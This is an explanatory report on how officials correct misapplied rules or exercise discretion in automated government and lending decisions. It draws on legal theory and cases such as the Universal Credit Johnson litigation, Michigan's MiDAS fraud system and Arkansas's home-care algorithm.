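# Human discretion and the correction of misapplied rules in automated decision systems

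## Rules, discretion and automated decisions

An automated decision system is software that makes, or recommends, a decision about a person. It may use fixed rules, a statistical score or a language model. Governments use these systems to pay benefits, assess tax and issue fines, and banks use them to decide who may borrow. Australian federal agencies use them in social services, taxation, aged care and veterans' entitlements, according to GovTech Review's *APS disclosure of automated decision-making could be improved*. Laws and agency policies often require that a person be able to step in when the software gets a case wrong.

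An official who changes an automated decision may be correcting an error or exercising discretion. Suppose the software rejects a student's grant application because a clerk typed the parents' income with an extra zero. An official who fixes the figure and pays the grant is making a correction. The rule required that result all along, so the official has no choice to make, and any competent colleague would do the same. Now suppose the income is right, but the law makes an allowance for students whose parents are "unwilling to pay". An official who decides that these parents are unwilling, when a sensible colleague might have decided otherwise, is exercising discretion, at least in the broad sense of authority to decide how a rule applies to a case.

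### The stages of a decision

Several people or programs handle a claim for a student grant before it is paid. The first step is to gather the facts, such as the student's age and course and the parents' income, either from a form the student fills in or from the tax office's records. Even this step can require human judgment. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch grant officials sometimes had to estimate the income of parents who ran small shops and kept no adequate accounts. A bad estimate makes the later results wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

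Then the facts go into the system. For years Dutch staff typed them in from paper forms, and later the students entered them themselves. The extra zero gets in at this step, and a clerk with the original document can remove it. Facts also go missing here, because a form has no box for a circumstance its designer did not think of.

Next the system applies a rule or computes a score. Somebody wrote the code, but nobody needs to be present when it runs. Anyone who wants to change what happens at this stage has to change the program, which also changes how the system handles every later claim.

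The software's output may settle the result or leave a choice, such as whether to refuse the claim or ask for more evidence. Some agencies have an official accept or reject what the software proposes. The NSW Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales, calls this arrangement "human-on-top" in the 2021 report *The new machinery of government*. At the other extreme, the software produces the result and puts it into effect.

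After that the agency sends a notice. An official can read it before it goes out, but it matters more that the student reads it, and the student can spot the extra zero only if the notice gives the income figure. People often do not know that software played any part in a decision about them. The NSW Ombudsman received complaints from people after the state's debt collector took money from their bank accounts for unpaid fines, sometimes emptying the accounts. They complained about the lost money, and none of them knew that software was involved.

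The last stage is review, when an official looks at the file if the student objects. In the Dutch agency after 1986, no person assessed the application before this stage, so a student who did not object never had a human decision-maker.

Software can be used at nearly all of these points. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, covers systems that make decisions, recommend them, show an official the relevant law, write a summary or preliminary assessment, or do part of the fact-finding. An assurance that "a human makes the final decision" is therefore weaker than it sounds, because that official may be relying on a data match and a summary that nobody has checked. The official also cannot catch the extra zero if the screen shows only the recommended result.

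### Rules and standards

Whether a person has anything to decide at these stages depends first on how the law is written. A rule sets out in advance the consequence of particular facts, such as the fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit. A standard states a test in general terms, such as "reasonable" or "fit and proper person", and someone must decide what it requires in each case.

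Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas whoever judges the case decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards cost more to use, both for people working out what they may do and for the officials or judges who apply them. An agency with a million similar claims a year therefore has good reason to want a rule, because the rule is drafted once and saves money on every claim. Drafting a rule for situations that are rare or hard to foresee is mostly wasted effort.

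A rule fits individual cases less well than discretion does, because it applies to some cases outside its purpose and misses some within it. The Dutch treatment of speeding, which Bovens and Zouridis also describe, shows what is lost and gained when a rule replaces discretion. Until 1990 speeding was a criminal matter, and officials could ask why the driver was in a hurry and whether anyone had been in danger. A prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign was missing. Under the administrative scheme that replaced this system, the measured speed determined the fine whatever the circumstances, even if a sign was missing. The new scheme also stopped police officers from giving one driver a warning and another a ticket because of the impression each made at the roadside, a practice few people would want back.

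Legislatures use both fixed rules and discretion, often in the same statute. They set a fixed rate and a fixed age limit, then add an open term for cases they could not foresee. The Commonwealth Ombudsman says policymakers make some functions discretionary so that agencies can fit the outcome to a person's circumstances.

The line between rules and standards is not sharp. *Rules, Standards, and Such* (2020) argues that lawyers disagree about where it falls and what exactly it measures, and that the distinction works best as an evocative image. "Income", for example, looks precise enough for a rule, but applying it to a shopkeeper with no accounts takes judgment. The article suggests that anyone applying a law ask instead whether the lawmaker was trying to be specific and so limit discretion. That is probably the better question for someone about to turn a statute into code.

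### Officials at the counter

Agencies had trouble combining equal treatment with attention to the individual long before they began automating decisions. In the classic account, *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, who deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. He argued that their decisions and routines effectively become public policy, whatever the legislature intended.

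Such officials must treat people alike by following rules set in advance, but they must also respond to each person's situation, which may require treating that person differently. Lipsky saw no stable balance between these demands, and described reformers who restricted discretion at some times and expanded it at others. For example, some health planners wrote a set procedure so that untrained staff could dispatch ambulances efficiently, while others wanted to replace untrained hospital admission clerks with professionals more sensitive to patients' problems.

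Lipsky doubted that more rules would eliminate officials' discretion. Welfare departments had huge, constantly changing sets of regulations, and nobody could follow more than the basics. Police officers had so many offences to enforce that they had to choose among them. Past a certain point, adding rules gives officials more to choose from. Lipsky also thought that much of the work was too complicated to reduce to a programmed format, and that the public wanted it done with some feeling for the people involved.

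He also saw problems with discretion. Officials with huge caseloads cannot give each case the attention that justifies leaving it to their discretion, so they process people in bulk. Their methods are tolerably fair at best, and at worst they rely on favouritism and stereotypes.

Lawyers use "discretion" to mean authority granted by law, but Lipsky uses it more broadly. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, follow him in defining it as a person's ability to use their own judgment in carrying out policy under complexity and uncertainty. This includes any latitude people have in practice, such as a police officer's ability to overlook an offence, whether or not a statute confers it. When software takes latitude away from officials, it may therefore be removing favouritism, a choice that the legislature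 wanted a person to make, or some of each.

### From the counter to the code

Bovens and Zouridis studied what happened to officials' discretion as computers arrived. Under the old Dutch student grant system, officials knew many of their students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. The ministry regarded a grant as more of a favour than a right. Girls could get less than boys on the ground that they could sew their own clothes. If the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he or she might decide that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education.

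Computers came into use in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the step before it. A template for the decision letter needs a fixed list of possible decisions. That list needs a standard way of reaching them, which determines the facts the agency will ask for. By the early 1980s, the officials formally responsible for each application were in practice pressing a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. The Student Finance Act of 1986 confirmed the change by setting out the assessment in great detail, and form processors replaced the allocating officers.

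In the late 1990s the form processors began to disappear too, as students entered their own data and the agency linked its computers to tax and municipal records. The remaining staff designed and managed the systems, ran the help desk or handled objections. The central claim about this system-level bureaucracy is that discretion moved to the designers rather than vanishing, since they now decided which definitions to use and what vague terms should mean. For example, they built one interpretation of the travel expense rules into the student finance software, and an administrative court rejected that interpretation. When a designer misreads a rule, the error can affect every case, rather than only some of those handled by one official.

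Bovens and Zouridis did not miss the old system, in which an official could look out of the window to check whether an applicant had come by car. But they worried that expert systems would bring "digital rigidity", the injustice of ignoring circumstances that ought to count. They proposed hardship clauses so that people could raise facts the algorithm had no place for. They also wanted agencies to publish their decision trees and parliaments to examine how the law was translated into software.

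Their evidence comes from two Dutch agencies, and they limited the argument to large organisations that handle thousands of routine legal decisions. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Law in "if this, then that" form converts easily into code, while law that only lists the interests to be weighed does not. They also cite research in comparable agencies, which found that most errors arose where the software supported a decision only in part and officials relied on it too heavily. If that holds generally, having an official approve what the software proposes, as many policies on human oversight prescribe, may be worse than either full automation or a decision made without the software.

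### Three kinds of system

Fixed-rule systems, like the Dutch ones, follow instructions that a programmer wrote, such as reducing a grant by a set amount if income exceeds a threshold. A person can in theory read the instructions and compare them with the statute, but the NSW Ombudsman warns that some have become too dense for anyone to realistically understand in full.

A statistical score is based on past cases. In a machine-learning system, software looks for patterns in historical data, weights the features that best predict some outcome, and applies those weights to new people. The score might estimate the chance that a borrower will default. No statute specifies what that estimate should be. Somebody still has to decide how to treat a borrower with a 20 per cent chance of default, and repayment would not prove the estimate wrong.

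Language models are also built by machine learning, but they learn from very large amounts of text and produce text. An agency can instruct one in ordinary words, give it a claimant's letter and ask whether the letter describes a reasonable excuse. The agency can then consider a reason that the form has no box for. But a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, or rely on a fact that is not in the file.

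Agencies combine fixed rules with machine learning. In New South Wales, machine learning picks out roadside photographs of drivers who seem to be holding a phone, an officer checks those images, and the state's revenue agency issues the penalty. Machine learning helps find the facts, and a fixed legal rule is then applied to them. The cameras had led to more than 260,000 penalties by late 2021.

Many disputed systems, however, contain no machine learning. A court in Western Australia used case-management software that dismissed a claim, without human involvement, once the claimant had taken no step for a set period. One man lost a debt claim this way when it was too late to bring a new one. In *Hemmett v Market Direct Group* (2018), which the NSW Ombudsman recounts, Western Australia's Supreme Court set the dismissal aside because the court rules allowed dismissal only from an "Inactive Cases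 List", which the software did not keep. The program only counted days, but it still misapplied the rule, and correcting the error took a Supreme Court judgment.

### What "human override" leaves open

Policies on automated decisions tend to answer such failures by promising that a human can override the system. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 of these policies and describes how policymakers hope human oversight will protect against errors and bias and also supply the individual judgment that algorithms lack. These are separate tasks. For a caseworker, catching the extra zero requires the source document and time to read it, while deciding whether parents are unwilling to pay requires authority and some idea of what the phrase is for.

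An override is any human change to a system's output. The person may be correcting a mistake, judging whether the facts meet an open term, choosing among results that the law permits, or making an exception to a rule that the system applied correctly. Official guidance does not always distinguish between these. For example, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's explanation of discretion groups provisions saying that a decision-maker "may" do something with tests such as "fit and proper person". A "may" provision can leave a choice even when every fact is agreed, whereas applying the "fit and proper person" test means judging whether a description is true of someone.

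This vagueness causes practical problems. A manager can read "staff may override the system" as permission to fix typing errors, while a lawyer reads it as a power to relieve hardship. Caseworkers who cannot see the underlying facts will not correct anything. Staff cannot lawfully make exceptions unless the law gives them that power, and if nobody has told them that an open term is theirs to decide, they will probably leave it to the software. An agency can have all of these problems and still truthfully report that its staff can override every decision.

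## How correcting a misapplied rule differs from exercising discretion

Policies use the word "override" for four different acts, which are easiest to tell apart when the facts stay almost the same. Suppose a benefits agency has a rule that a jobseeker's payment stops if they miss an appointment without good reason. Every evening, its software compares the appointment list with the attendance records and stops the payment of anyone who did not attend. Ms Hale, a claimant, finds that her payment has stopped and calls the agency.

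Suppose first that her appointment was on the 14th and she attended, but a clerk had entered the 12th, so the software found no attendance on that day. She still has the letter with the right date. A rule is misapplied when its result in a case differs from what it requires when read properly and applied to the true facts. Here the agency read the rule properly but applied it to the wrong date. The caseworker who reinstates her payment is making a correction, a human change that restores the result the rule required.

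Now suppose the date was right, and Ms Hale missed the appointment because the bus company cancelled her bus. The software has no field for this reason, so somebody has to decide whether it is a good one, which may depend on when the next bus ran and whether she phoned. This is judgment under an open term, which means deciding whether the facts fit a word that the rule leaves open. Officials who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether the reason is good.

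Suppose instead that she overslept and admits it, and that under the statute the agency "may" stop the payment. She had no good reason, but the caseworker still has to decide whether to stop the payment. She has never missed an appointment before, and a warning might work as well. This is discretion in the strict sense, because the law permits more than one result. Australia's parliament created such discretion when it replaced "must" with "may" in its rules on cancelling jobseekers' payments.

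Finally, suppose she overslept and the word in the statute is "must". The software has the right facts and the right rule, but she has two children and no savings, and she will lose the flat without the payment. A caseworker who continues the payment is making an exception, which means departing from the result of a correctly applied rule because that result defeats the rule's purpose or causes undue hardship. Even a kind exception is unlawful unless some other provision allows it.

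| | Wrong date: correction | Cancelled bus: judgment under an open term | Overslept, "may stop": discretionary choice | Overslept, "must stop", severe hardship: exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there one right answer? | Yes | In clear cases; sensible officials may differ over the rest | No, the law permits several | The rule gives one, and the issue is whether to depart from it |
| Who has authority? | Any official with the evidence and access to the record | The official who decides what counts as a good reason | The official to whom the law gives the choice | Only someone with a separate power, such as a hardship clause |
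| Must like cases change too? | Yes, wherever the same fault occurred | The same facts should get the same answer | Not automatically, though unexplained differences are unfair | Others in similar hardship should get the same consideration |
| Does the software need repair? | Yes, if the code or the form caused the fault | Yes, if it decides without asking for the reason | Yes, if it stops payments without leaving the choice to a person | No, but staff need a way to hold the payment |
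| What reasons must the official record? | The evidence for the true date | The facts, and why they do or do not amount to a good reason | What the official took into account and why it favoured this result | The power used, the hardship, and why the usual result was wrong here |
| What can an appeal test? | Whether the date was wrong | The facts, the meaning of the term and often the conclusion | Whether the official used the choice lawfully; on a full appeal, the choice itself | Whether the power existed and whether the official properly considered it |

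The difference that probably matters most in practice is how the agency treats like cases. If a clerk mistyped one date, the agency can just fix that record, but if the software shifted every date in a batch, the agency owes the same correction to everyone affected, including people who never complained. If it treats complaints about the error as pleas for leniency, it will pay only the people who complain. By contrast, letting one person who overslept off with a warning does not show that any other decision was wrong. A manager who then ordered staff to warn every first-time offender, without exception, would risk fettering, which means unlawfully binding oneself in advance to use a discretion in only one way.

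Recording the wrong reason for a decision causes harm even when the claimant gets her money. If the caseworker accepts the letter with the right date but restores the payment "as a matter of discretion", the record still shows a missed appointment, and the next missed appointment may bring a heavier penalty. If the caseworker excuses Ms Hale for oversleeping but enters "system error", programmers will look for a fault that does not exist, and an auditor will not see that the caseworker used discretion.

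A correction can still be difficult. Ms Hale may have lost the letter, or she may say that she came on the right day and a receptionist sent her away. Officials could disagree about whether to believe her, but that would be a disagreement about what happened, which footage from the waiting room could settle. Deciding whether a cancelled bus is a good reason takes judgement even when everyone agrees on what happened.

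The scope of an appeal also depends on its type. On a full appeal, the tribunal takes the official's place and can decide that a warning was enough. On judicial review, a court asks only whether the official acted lawfully, so it will let a harsh choice stand if a reasonable official could have made it.

### Is there a right answer about the bus?

Legal philosophers have argued since the 1950s about cases like the cancelled bus. H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are less clear. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra.

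In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart pointed out that law could not work unless most people could recognise particular acts and things as examples of general classes. They usually can, but nobody who drafts a rule can foresee every case, and its wording does not settle the cases at the edges. Hart called this the open texture of law, and thought that officials and judges must make a choice in those cases. "Good reason" is much vaguer than Hart's example, "vehicle", but it also has clear cases. A claimant who was in an ambulance had a good reason, and one who preferred to stay in bed did not. A programmer could write code for the ambulance case if the agency had hospital records, but would have to guess whether a late bus was a good reason.

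H.L.A. Hart's essay *Discretion*, written at Harvard in 1956 but not published until 2013, begins by asking what discretion is. According to Geoffrey Shaw's *H.L.A. Hart's Lost Essay*, Hart placed it between arbitrary choice and the application of a determinate rule. An official who decides by tossing a coin is not exercising discretion in this sense, and neither is one who applies a rule by reading the date off a letter.

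Dajović, in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited*, distinguishes two main types of discretion in Hart's account, express and tacit. A legislature grants discretion expressly when it writes "may". It grants discretion tacitly when it uses a word that does not settle a case, such as "vehicle" when an official must decide whether an electric scooter counts as one. Agencies are more likely to overlook tacit discretion because nothing in the text indicates to a programmer that there is a decision to make.

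In *The Model of Rules*, the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) distinguished a weak sense of "discretion" from a strong one. He imagined a sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant has discretion in the weak sense because it may be hard to tell who they are, so he needs judgment to apply a standard that someone else set. If the order is to take any five men, he has discretion in the strong sense, because no standard controls that choice. People can still criticise him for choosing stupidly or out of spite, but they cannot say that he disobeyed.

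Deciding about the bus takes discretion in the weak sense. Choosing between a warning and a stopped payment comes close to discretion in the strong sense, but falls short because public law requires officials to act reasonably and for the purposes of the statute even where they have a choice. German law similarly distinguishes discretion in choosing the consequence from a margin of assessment in deciding whether an open term applies.

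Dworkin also noted another weak sense, in which an official has discretion because nobody can review the decision. A decision can be final in this sense whether or not it has a right answer. If an agency allows no appeal over appointment dates, the caseworker has the last word on whether Ms Hale's appointment was on the 12th, but can still be wrong. Official policies that describe unreviewable decisions as "discretionary" mix up having the last word with there being no right answer.

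Hart and Dworkin disagreed about whether the law always provides an answer in hard cases. Hart thought it sometimes doesn't, and that the judge must then make new law. Dworkin replied that legal principles still bind the judge, who has a duty to find the answer they support. If Dworkin is right, deciding about the bus is more like a correction than it looks, and an appeal body that disagrees with the caseworker should substitute its own view. If Hart is right, the appeal body has more reason to respect a sensible decision by the official whom the legislature trusted to make it. An agency doesn't have to settle this dispute, because on either view the caseworker can decide badly and owes Ms Hale reasons, and software that collected no information about the bus cannot have decided the matter properly.

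### Exceptions and the purpose of a rule

The idea of an exception is much older. In *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observed that legislators have to write general laws even where no general statement is always correct, so they lay down what holds in most cases, knowing that it will fail in some. When it does, he thought it right to fill the gap as the lawgiver would have done if present. He compared such a decision to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit each stone.

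Aristotle described equity as a "correction" of legal justice, but in this report's terms it is an exception. In his account, the law is correctly laid down and the official applies it correctly, but human affairs are too varied for a general rule to fit every case. Repairing the software therefore does not help a claimant such as Ms Hale when the statute uses the word "must".

His account leaves open who may act as the absent lawgiver. An Athenian juror had considerable freedom to do so, but a caseworker in a modern benefits agency has only the powers delegated by statute or by a superior. Guessing what the legislature would have wanted is also risky, because it may have considered hardship and decided against an exception. A caseworker who lacks the power to make an exception can still, for example, refer the case to someone who has it.

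Frederick Schauer, an American legal theorist, explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why even well-drafted rules have this problem. A restaurant owner bans dogs to spare customers annoyance. The ban covers too much, because some dogs are well behaved, and too little, because it doesn't exclude people who annoy other customers. The owner may still sensibly keep it, since staff can apply it without arguing about each dog's behavior. A rule no longer works as a rule if its users set it aside whenever it gives a poor result.

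A rule can cover too many cases or too few, but exceptions such as hardship clauses usually help only when it covers too many. The rule on missed appointments covers Ms Hale, who overslept once, but not a man who attends every appointment and refuses to speak. A caseworker who thinks the man deserves to lose his payment cannot use an exception to stop it, because the state needs legal authority to take an entitlement away. The rule would have to be amended to cover him.

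*Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), by the computer scientist Reuben Binns, argues that individual justice needs human judgment. By individual justice, Binns means assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. Software applies generalisations that somebody wrote in advance or that a model derived from past data. The argument is persuasive for the cancelled bus and the threatened flat. It gives little reason to have a person check for the wrong date, since a program that compared letters with the database might catch more such errors than a tired caseworker would. Binns also recognises that officials who look at each case separately may treat similar people differently.

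Human involvement has purposes beyond changing results. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists nine roles. The corrective role covers fixing errors, adapting an output to an unusual situation and countering bias. A person may also take over when a system fails, give reasons that make a decision legitimate, protect the dignity of those affected, take the blame, slow the process down, help users deal with the system, or serve as a sign that someone has considered human values. The ninth role, the "warm body", exists to preserve a job.

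Only fixing errors fits the definition of correction used here. Adapting an output to the situation could mean accepting a cancelled bus as a good reason, choosing a warning, or sparing a family hardship, and the official's authority differs in each case.

### When purpose turns an exception into a correction

One objection to the distinction is that it depends on how one reads the rule. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) answered Hart with the example of a group that wants to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Fuller thought that nobody could say whether a rule against vehicles forbids this without asking what the rule was for. If it exists to keep the park quiet and safe, an official who allows the memorial is applying the rule correctly, not making an exception, and an official who refused permission would need correcting. Ms Hale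 could try the same argument. She might say that if the rule is there to get people into work, it was never meant for a mother who will be homeless next month.

*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) separates two issues that this debate had not distinguished: whether a rule's words have a clear meaning, and whether officials should follow that meaning when the result is foolish. Fuller's truck is plainly a vehicle, so his example raises only the second issue. Legal systems differ over how far officials should then follow the rule's words or its purpose. On this view, whether letting in the truck is a correction or an exception depends on the interpretive practice of the park's legal system.

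English judges had to decide this kind of question in litigation over Universal Credit, the United Kingdom's main benefit for people on low incomes. The Department for Work and Pensions assesses the benefit monthly, and software reduces the award according to the earnings that employers report to the tax authority. Each monthly assessment period is counted from the date of the claimant's first claim. Claimants with children can earn a certain amount, called the work allowance, before the reduction starts. In 2017 the allowance was £192 a month for those who also received help with housing, and the award fell by 63 pence for every pound earned above it.

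Danielle Johnson, a single mother who worked in a school kitchen, had claimed on the last day of August. Her employer paid her on the last banking day of each month. Her November salary arrived on 30 November 2017 and her December salary on 29 December, because the 31st was a Sunday. Both payments fell in the same assessment period, so the software counted two salaries in that period and none in the next.

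For a claimant with monthly pay of £472 and a maximum award of about £950, one salary in a period reduces the award by 63 per cent of £280, leaving about £774. Two salaries reduce it by 63 per cent of £752, leaving about £476, and a period with no salary brings the full £950. A claimant who has two salaries in one month and none in the next therefore gets about £1,426 over the two months, instead of the £1,547 she would get with one salary in each. The missing £121 is 63 per cent of the allowance she could not use. Someone paid on this pattern lost the allowance four times in 2018, or about £484, and Ms Johnson herself put the loss at £500 a year. Payments also varied widely from month to month. Claire Woods, another claimant, received £64 after one double month and well over £1,000 after months in which the software recorded no pay.

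Ms Johnson asked the department to reconsider. An official replied, "I cannot make a change to the original decision." The employer's information was accurate and on time, and the official believed the regulations left no choice.

Four claimants went to court, and in *Johnson & Ors v SSWP* (Singh and Lewis, 2019) the High Court held that the department had misread its own regulations. Under regulation 54, the calculation of earned income "in respect of" an assessment period is "to be based on" the amounts received in it. The judges reasoned that an amount "based on" receipts need not equal them, so the department had to adjust the figure if a salary plainly belonged to another month. The claimants had initially assumed that the department's reading was correct and argued that the result was irrational, until the judges raised the question of interpretation at the hearing.

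The department objected that Universal Credit depended on automation and that staff would have to make any such adjustment by hand. Singh and Lewis answered that the regulations "cannot be distorted to give effect to a design" that was wrong in law. They noted that the regulations already provided for manual decisions when an employer's information was unreliable. On this view the software had misapplied the rule, and Ms Johnson was entitled to a correction.

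The Court of Appeal disagreed with the High Court about the rule but still found for the claimants. Rose (2020) wrote the main judgment in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* and concluded "with some reluctance" that the department had read regulation 54 correctly. Rose reasoned that the regulation also covered people with bonuses, commissions and lump sums for work spread over several months, and that the High Court's reading left it unclear which of these needed an adjustment. The words "based on" had a simpler explanation, since other regulations already required the department to subtract such things as expenses from what a person received. If the drafters had wanted a computer to do the calculation, a court could also take that aim into account when interpreting the regulation.

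According to Rose, the unlawful act was the minister's failure to write an exception into the regulations. The department accepted that the effect on these claimants was arbitrary and served no policy, but defended the lack of an exception by citing the need for clear rules and the cost of changing the software. Its witness said that rebuilding the calculator would cost at least about £7.35 million, and that the alternative, a manual adjustment, would take an hour and a half each time. Rose did not accept that the problem was so hard to fix, because weekends and bank holidays are predictable and the department had amended the regulations many times without "fatally upsetting the computer". As many as 85,000 claimants might be affected. Ms Woods had been reluctant to accept a promotion because of the double months, although a main aim of Universal Credit was to encourage work. Rose concluded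 that no reasonable minister would have left the problem alone.

Lord Justice Underhill agreed, but stressed that hard results in some individual cases do not make a system irrational. He reached his decision in this case because the harm was common and predictable, claimants could do nothing to avoid it, and no principle of the scheme required it.

Considering the same payments and the same wording, the High Court treated the fault as a misapplied rule, while the Court of Appeal treated it as the lack of an exception to a rule that the software had applied correctly. The fault could also be seen as bad data. The tax authority's guidance told employers who paid early because of a bank holiday to report the usual pay date, and if every employer had done so, the problem would have disappeared for people whose contracts set the last day of the month as pay day. Rose, however, found nothing inaccurate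 in what these employers had reported.

The objection is right that the facts alone do not tell us whether a change is a correction. It is less convincing as a reason to drop the distinction, because the answer determined what a tribunal could do. If the department had misread the regulation, a tribunal could have recalculated every affected award under the proper reading. After the Court of Appeal's decision, that was impossible. In *JN v SSWP (UC)* (Wright, 2023), a hospital records assistant had received no Universal Credit for four assessment periods in 2020 because each contained two salary payments. The Upper Tribunal set the department's four decisions aside as unlawful but could not replace them. The old calculation was irrational, the amended one did not apply to earlier periods, and striking out a few words would not have produced a workable rule, so only the minister could put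 things right. Wright also noted that staff had apparently overridden the computer to adjust some of Ms Johnson's own payments after the High Court ruling, so the obstacle was not purely technical.

According to the High Court, the official who told Ms Johnson that nothing could be changed was wrong. On the Court of Appeal's view, the official was right about the text of the regulations but the decision was still unlawful, which no caseworker could have worked out while handling a claim.

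The minister amended the rules in November 2020. Under *The Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020*, the department "may" move a payment to another period to keep a regular pattern if an employer pays someone monthly and reports two payments in one period. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) describes the aim as ordinarily counting no more than one monthly salary from an employer in each period, and estimates that the issue affects less than 1 per cent of working claimants. On paper, officials now have discretion over an adjustment they had no power to make in 2018, though they would need an unusually good reason to refuse it to someone in Ms Johnson's position.

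The Court of Appeal seems to have had the stronger argument about regulation 54. A correction ought to rest on a reading that officials can apply to everyone, including people for whom it is inconvenient, and the High Court never said what its reading meant for a salesperson's annual bonus. But both courts relied on the regulation's purpose. The High Court emphasised letting parents keep part of their wages each month, and the Court of Appeal emphasised automatic calculation. A rule can have several purposes, so following Fuller's advice to ask what a rule is for will not always produce one answer.

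Using automation as a guide to what a rule means is also uncomfortable. In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, Meers traces the double counting to the design of the computer system. If drafters write rules to suit a computer and judges interpret them in light of that aim, fewer of the computer's results will count as misapplications. People harmed by those results must then show that the rule itself is irrational. Rose called the threshold for that "very high", and Ms Johnson needed more than two years of litigation to meet it.

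### What "error" means for a score

Another objection is that the definition of a misapplied rule assumes a required result, but no statute specifies one for a statistical score. Suppose a model gives each of 100 loan applicants a 20 per cent chance of defaulting. If the model is accurate, a bank that refuses all 100 turns away about 80 people who would have repaid, and each of them might reasonably say that the bank was wrong about them. Yet the software did what its designers intended, and nobody could have used the score to identify those 80 people.

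"Misapplied" therefore needs a narrower meaning for scores. A score is misapplied when it rests on false data, such as another person's unpaid debt, or when the program departs from its specification, for instance by reading monthly income as annual. It is also misapplied when staff use the wrong cut-off, or use the score on people or for decisions outside its approved purpose. In each case, accurate data, the specification or the agency's policy required a particular result, and a caseworker with the right information can restore it.

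A model can also be bad without anyone misapplying it. If 35 of the 100 applicants default, the model has underestimated the risk for people like them. An analyst can find this by comparing scores with outcomes across many cases, which a caseworker with one file cannot do. The model's owner then has to retrain or replace it, because changing one applicant's score by hand leaves the same model scoring everyone else. If only 20 default, as predicted, refusing the other 80 does not call for a correction or a new model. Those refusals result from how much risk the lender chose to accept, which the lender could change by moving the cut-off.

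Caseworkers often have information that a model lacks. Suppose an applicant missed several payments during an illness and has since recovered and gone back to work. The missed payments are real, so the score is correct in the narrow sense. A caseworker who approves the loan anyway is making a different prediction. The lender's rules determine whether that counts as judgment under an open term, a discretionary choice or an exception. The caseworker's prediction may be better or worse than the model's, and calling it a correction would assume that the caseworker is right before anyone has seen whether the applicant repays.

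An agency can also misapply a rule in the original sense by treating a predictive score as the answer to a legal question about an individual. Suppose the benefits agency trained a model on past missed appointments and found that 90 per cent of claimants with Ms Hale's record had no good reason. Even if that figure were accurate, the agency would misapply the rule if it stopped her payment because of it on the day the bus company cancelled her bus. The rule depends on her own reason for missing the appointment, and nobody had asked her for it.

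## How automated systems misapply rules and what correction requires

Automated systems can misapply rules because the data is wrong or missing, the code does not match the rule, the designers used an easier measurement instead of the legal test, or the agency misread the law before the code was written. A caseworker with the right document can spot a wrong date in a single file. But if the agency misread the law, even a careful caseworker will see nothing wrong, because every file matches the staff instructions.

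### Wrong or missing data

In 2013 Michigan replaced its thirty-year-old unemployment insurance software with a $47 million system called MiDAS. It also laid off a third of the agency's staff, including nearly all the fraud investigators. In *Code and Consequences*, Gilman (2026) describes how MiDAS then searched incomplete records for fraud. The agency had converted its old data inaccurately, and the system did not take in paper documents that claimants had sent more recently.

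MiDAS also estimated weekly earnings by averaging a claimant's earnings over the quarter. Suppose a welder earned $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and truthfully reported no earnings for the other eight. Her $6,500 averages $500 a week, so the MiDAS estimate would contradict her report for every week she was out of work.

When MiDAS found such a discrepancy, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Because it searched back six years, many of the people it flagged had stopped claiming long ago and had no reason to log in. The agency did not write or call to tell them. If a claimant did not reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, but nobody asked whether the person had lied or made a mistake.

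Between October 2013 and August 2015 the agency accused more than 40,000 people in this way and demanded up to four times the original benefits, plus interest. A later check of more than 22,000 fraud findings showed that 93 per cent involved no fraud.

A caseworker who opened the welder's file would have seen no reported earnings, a computer record that showed some, and an unanswered questionnaire, which together look like fraud. Her employer's weekly payroll would have cleared her in minutes. The caseworker could therefore have found the error from this one case, but only by requesting the payroll, which was not in the file. In 2017 Michigan passed a law requiring human involvement in fraud findings, which will help only if the reviewer gets the payroll.

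### Faulty code

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide the hours of home care that disabled and elderly people would get under Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. Until then, a nurse had set the hours after visiting the patient. Under the new system the nurse asked a standard set of questions, and the software sorted the patient into a group with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

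The journalist Colin Lecher reported in 2018 that the software contained at least two coding errors. A contractor had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes, and another error mishandled cerebral palsy, producing wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by giving them too few hours of care. Other cuts occurred when the algorithm was working as its designers intended.

A nurse looking at one of these files would have seen the right diagnosis, the right answers and a surprisingly low number of hours. She might have suspected a fault but could not have told from that file whether the program had ignored the diagnosis or the state had become less generous. To find out, someone had to run the program on the same answers with and without the diagnosis, or work through the calculation by hand and compare the result with the algorithm's specification.

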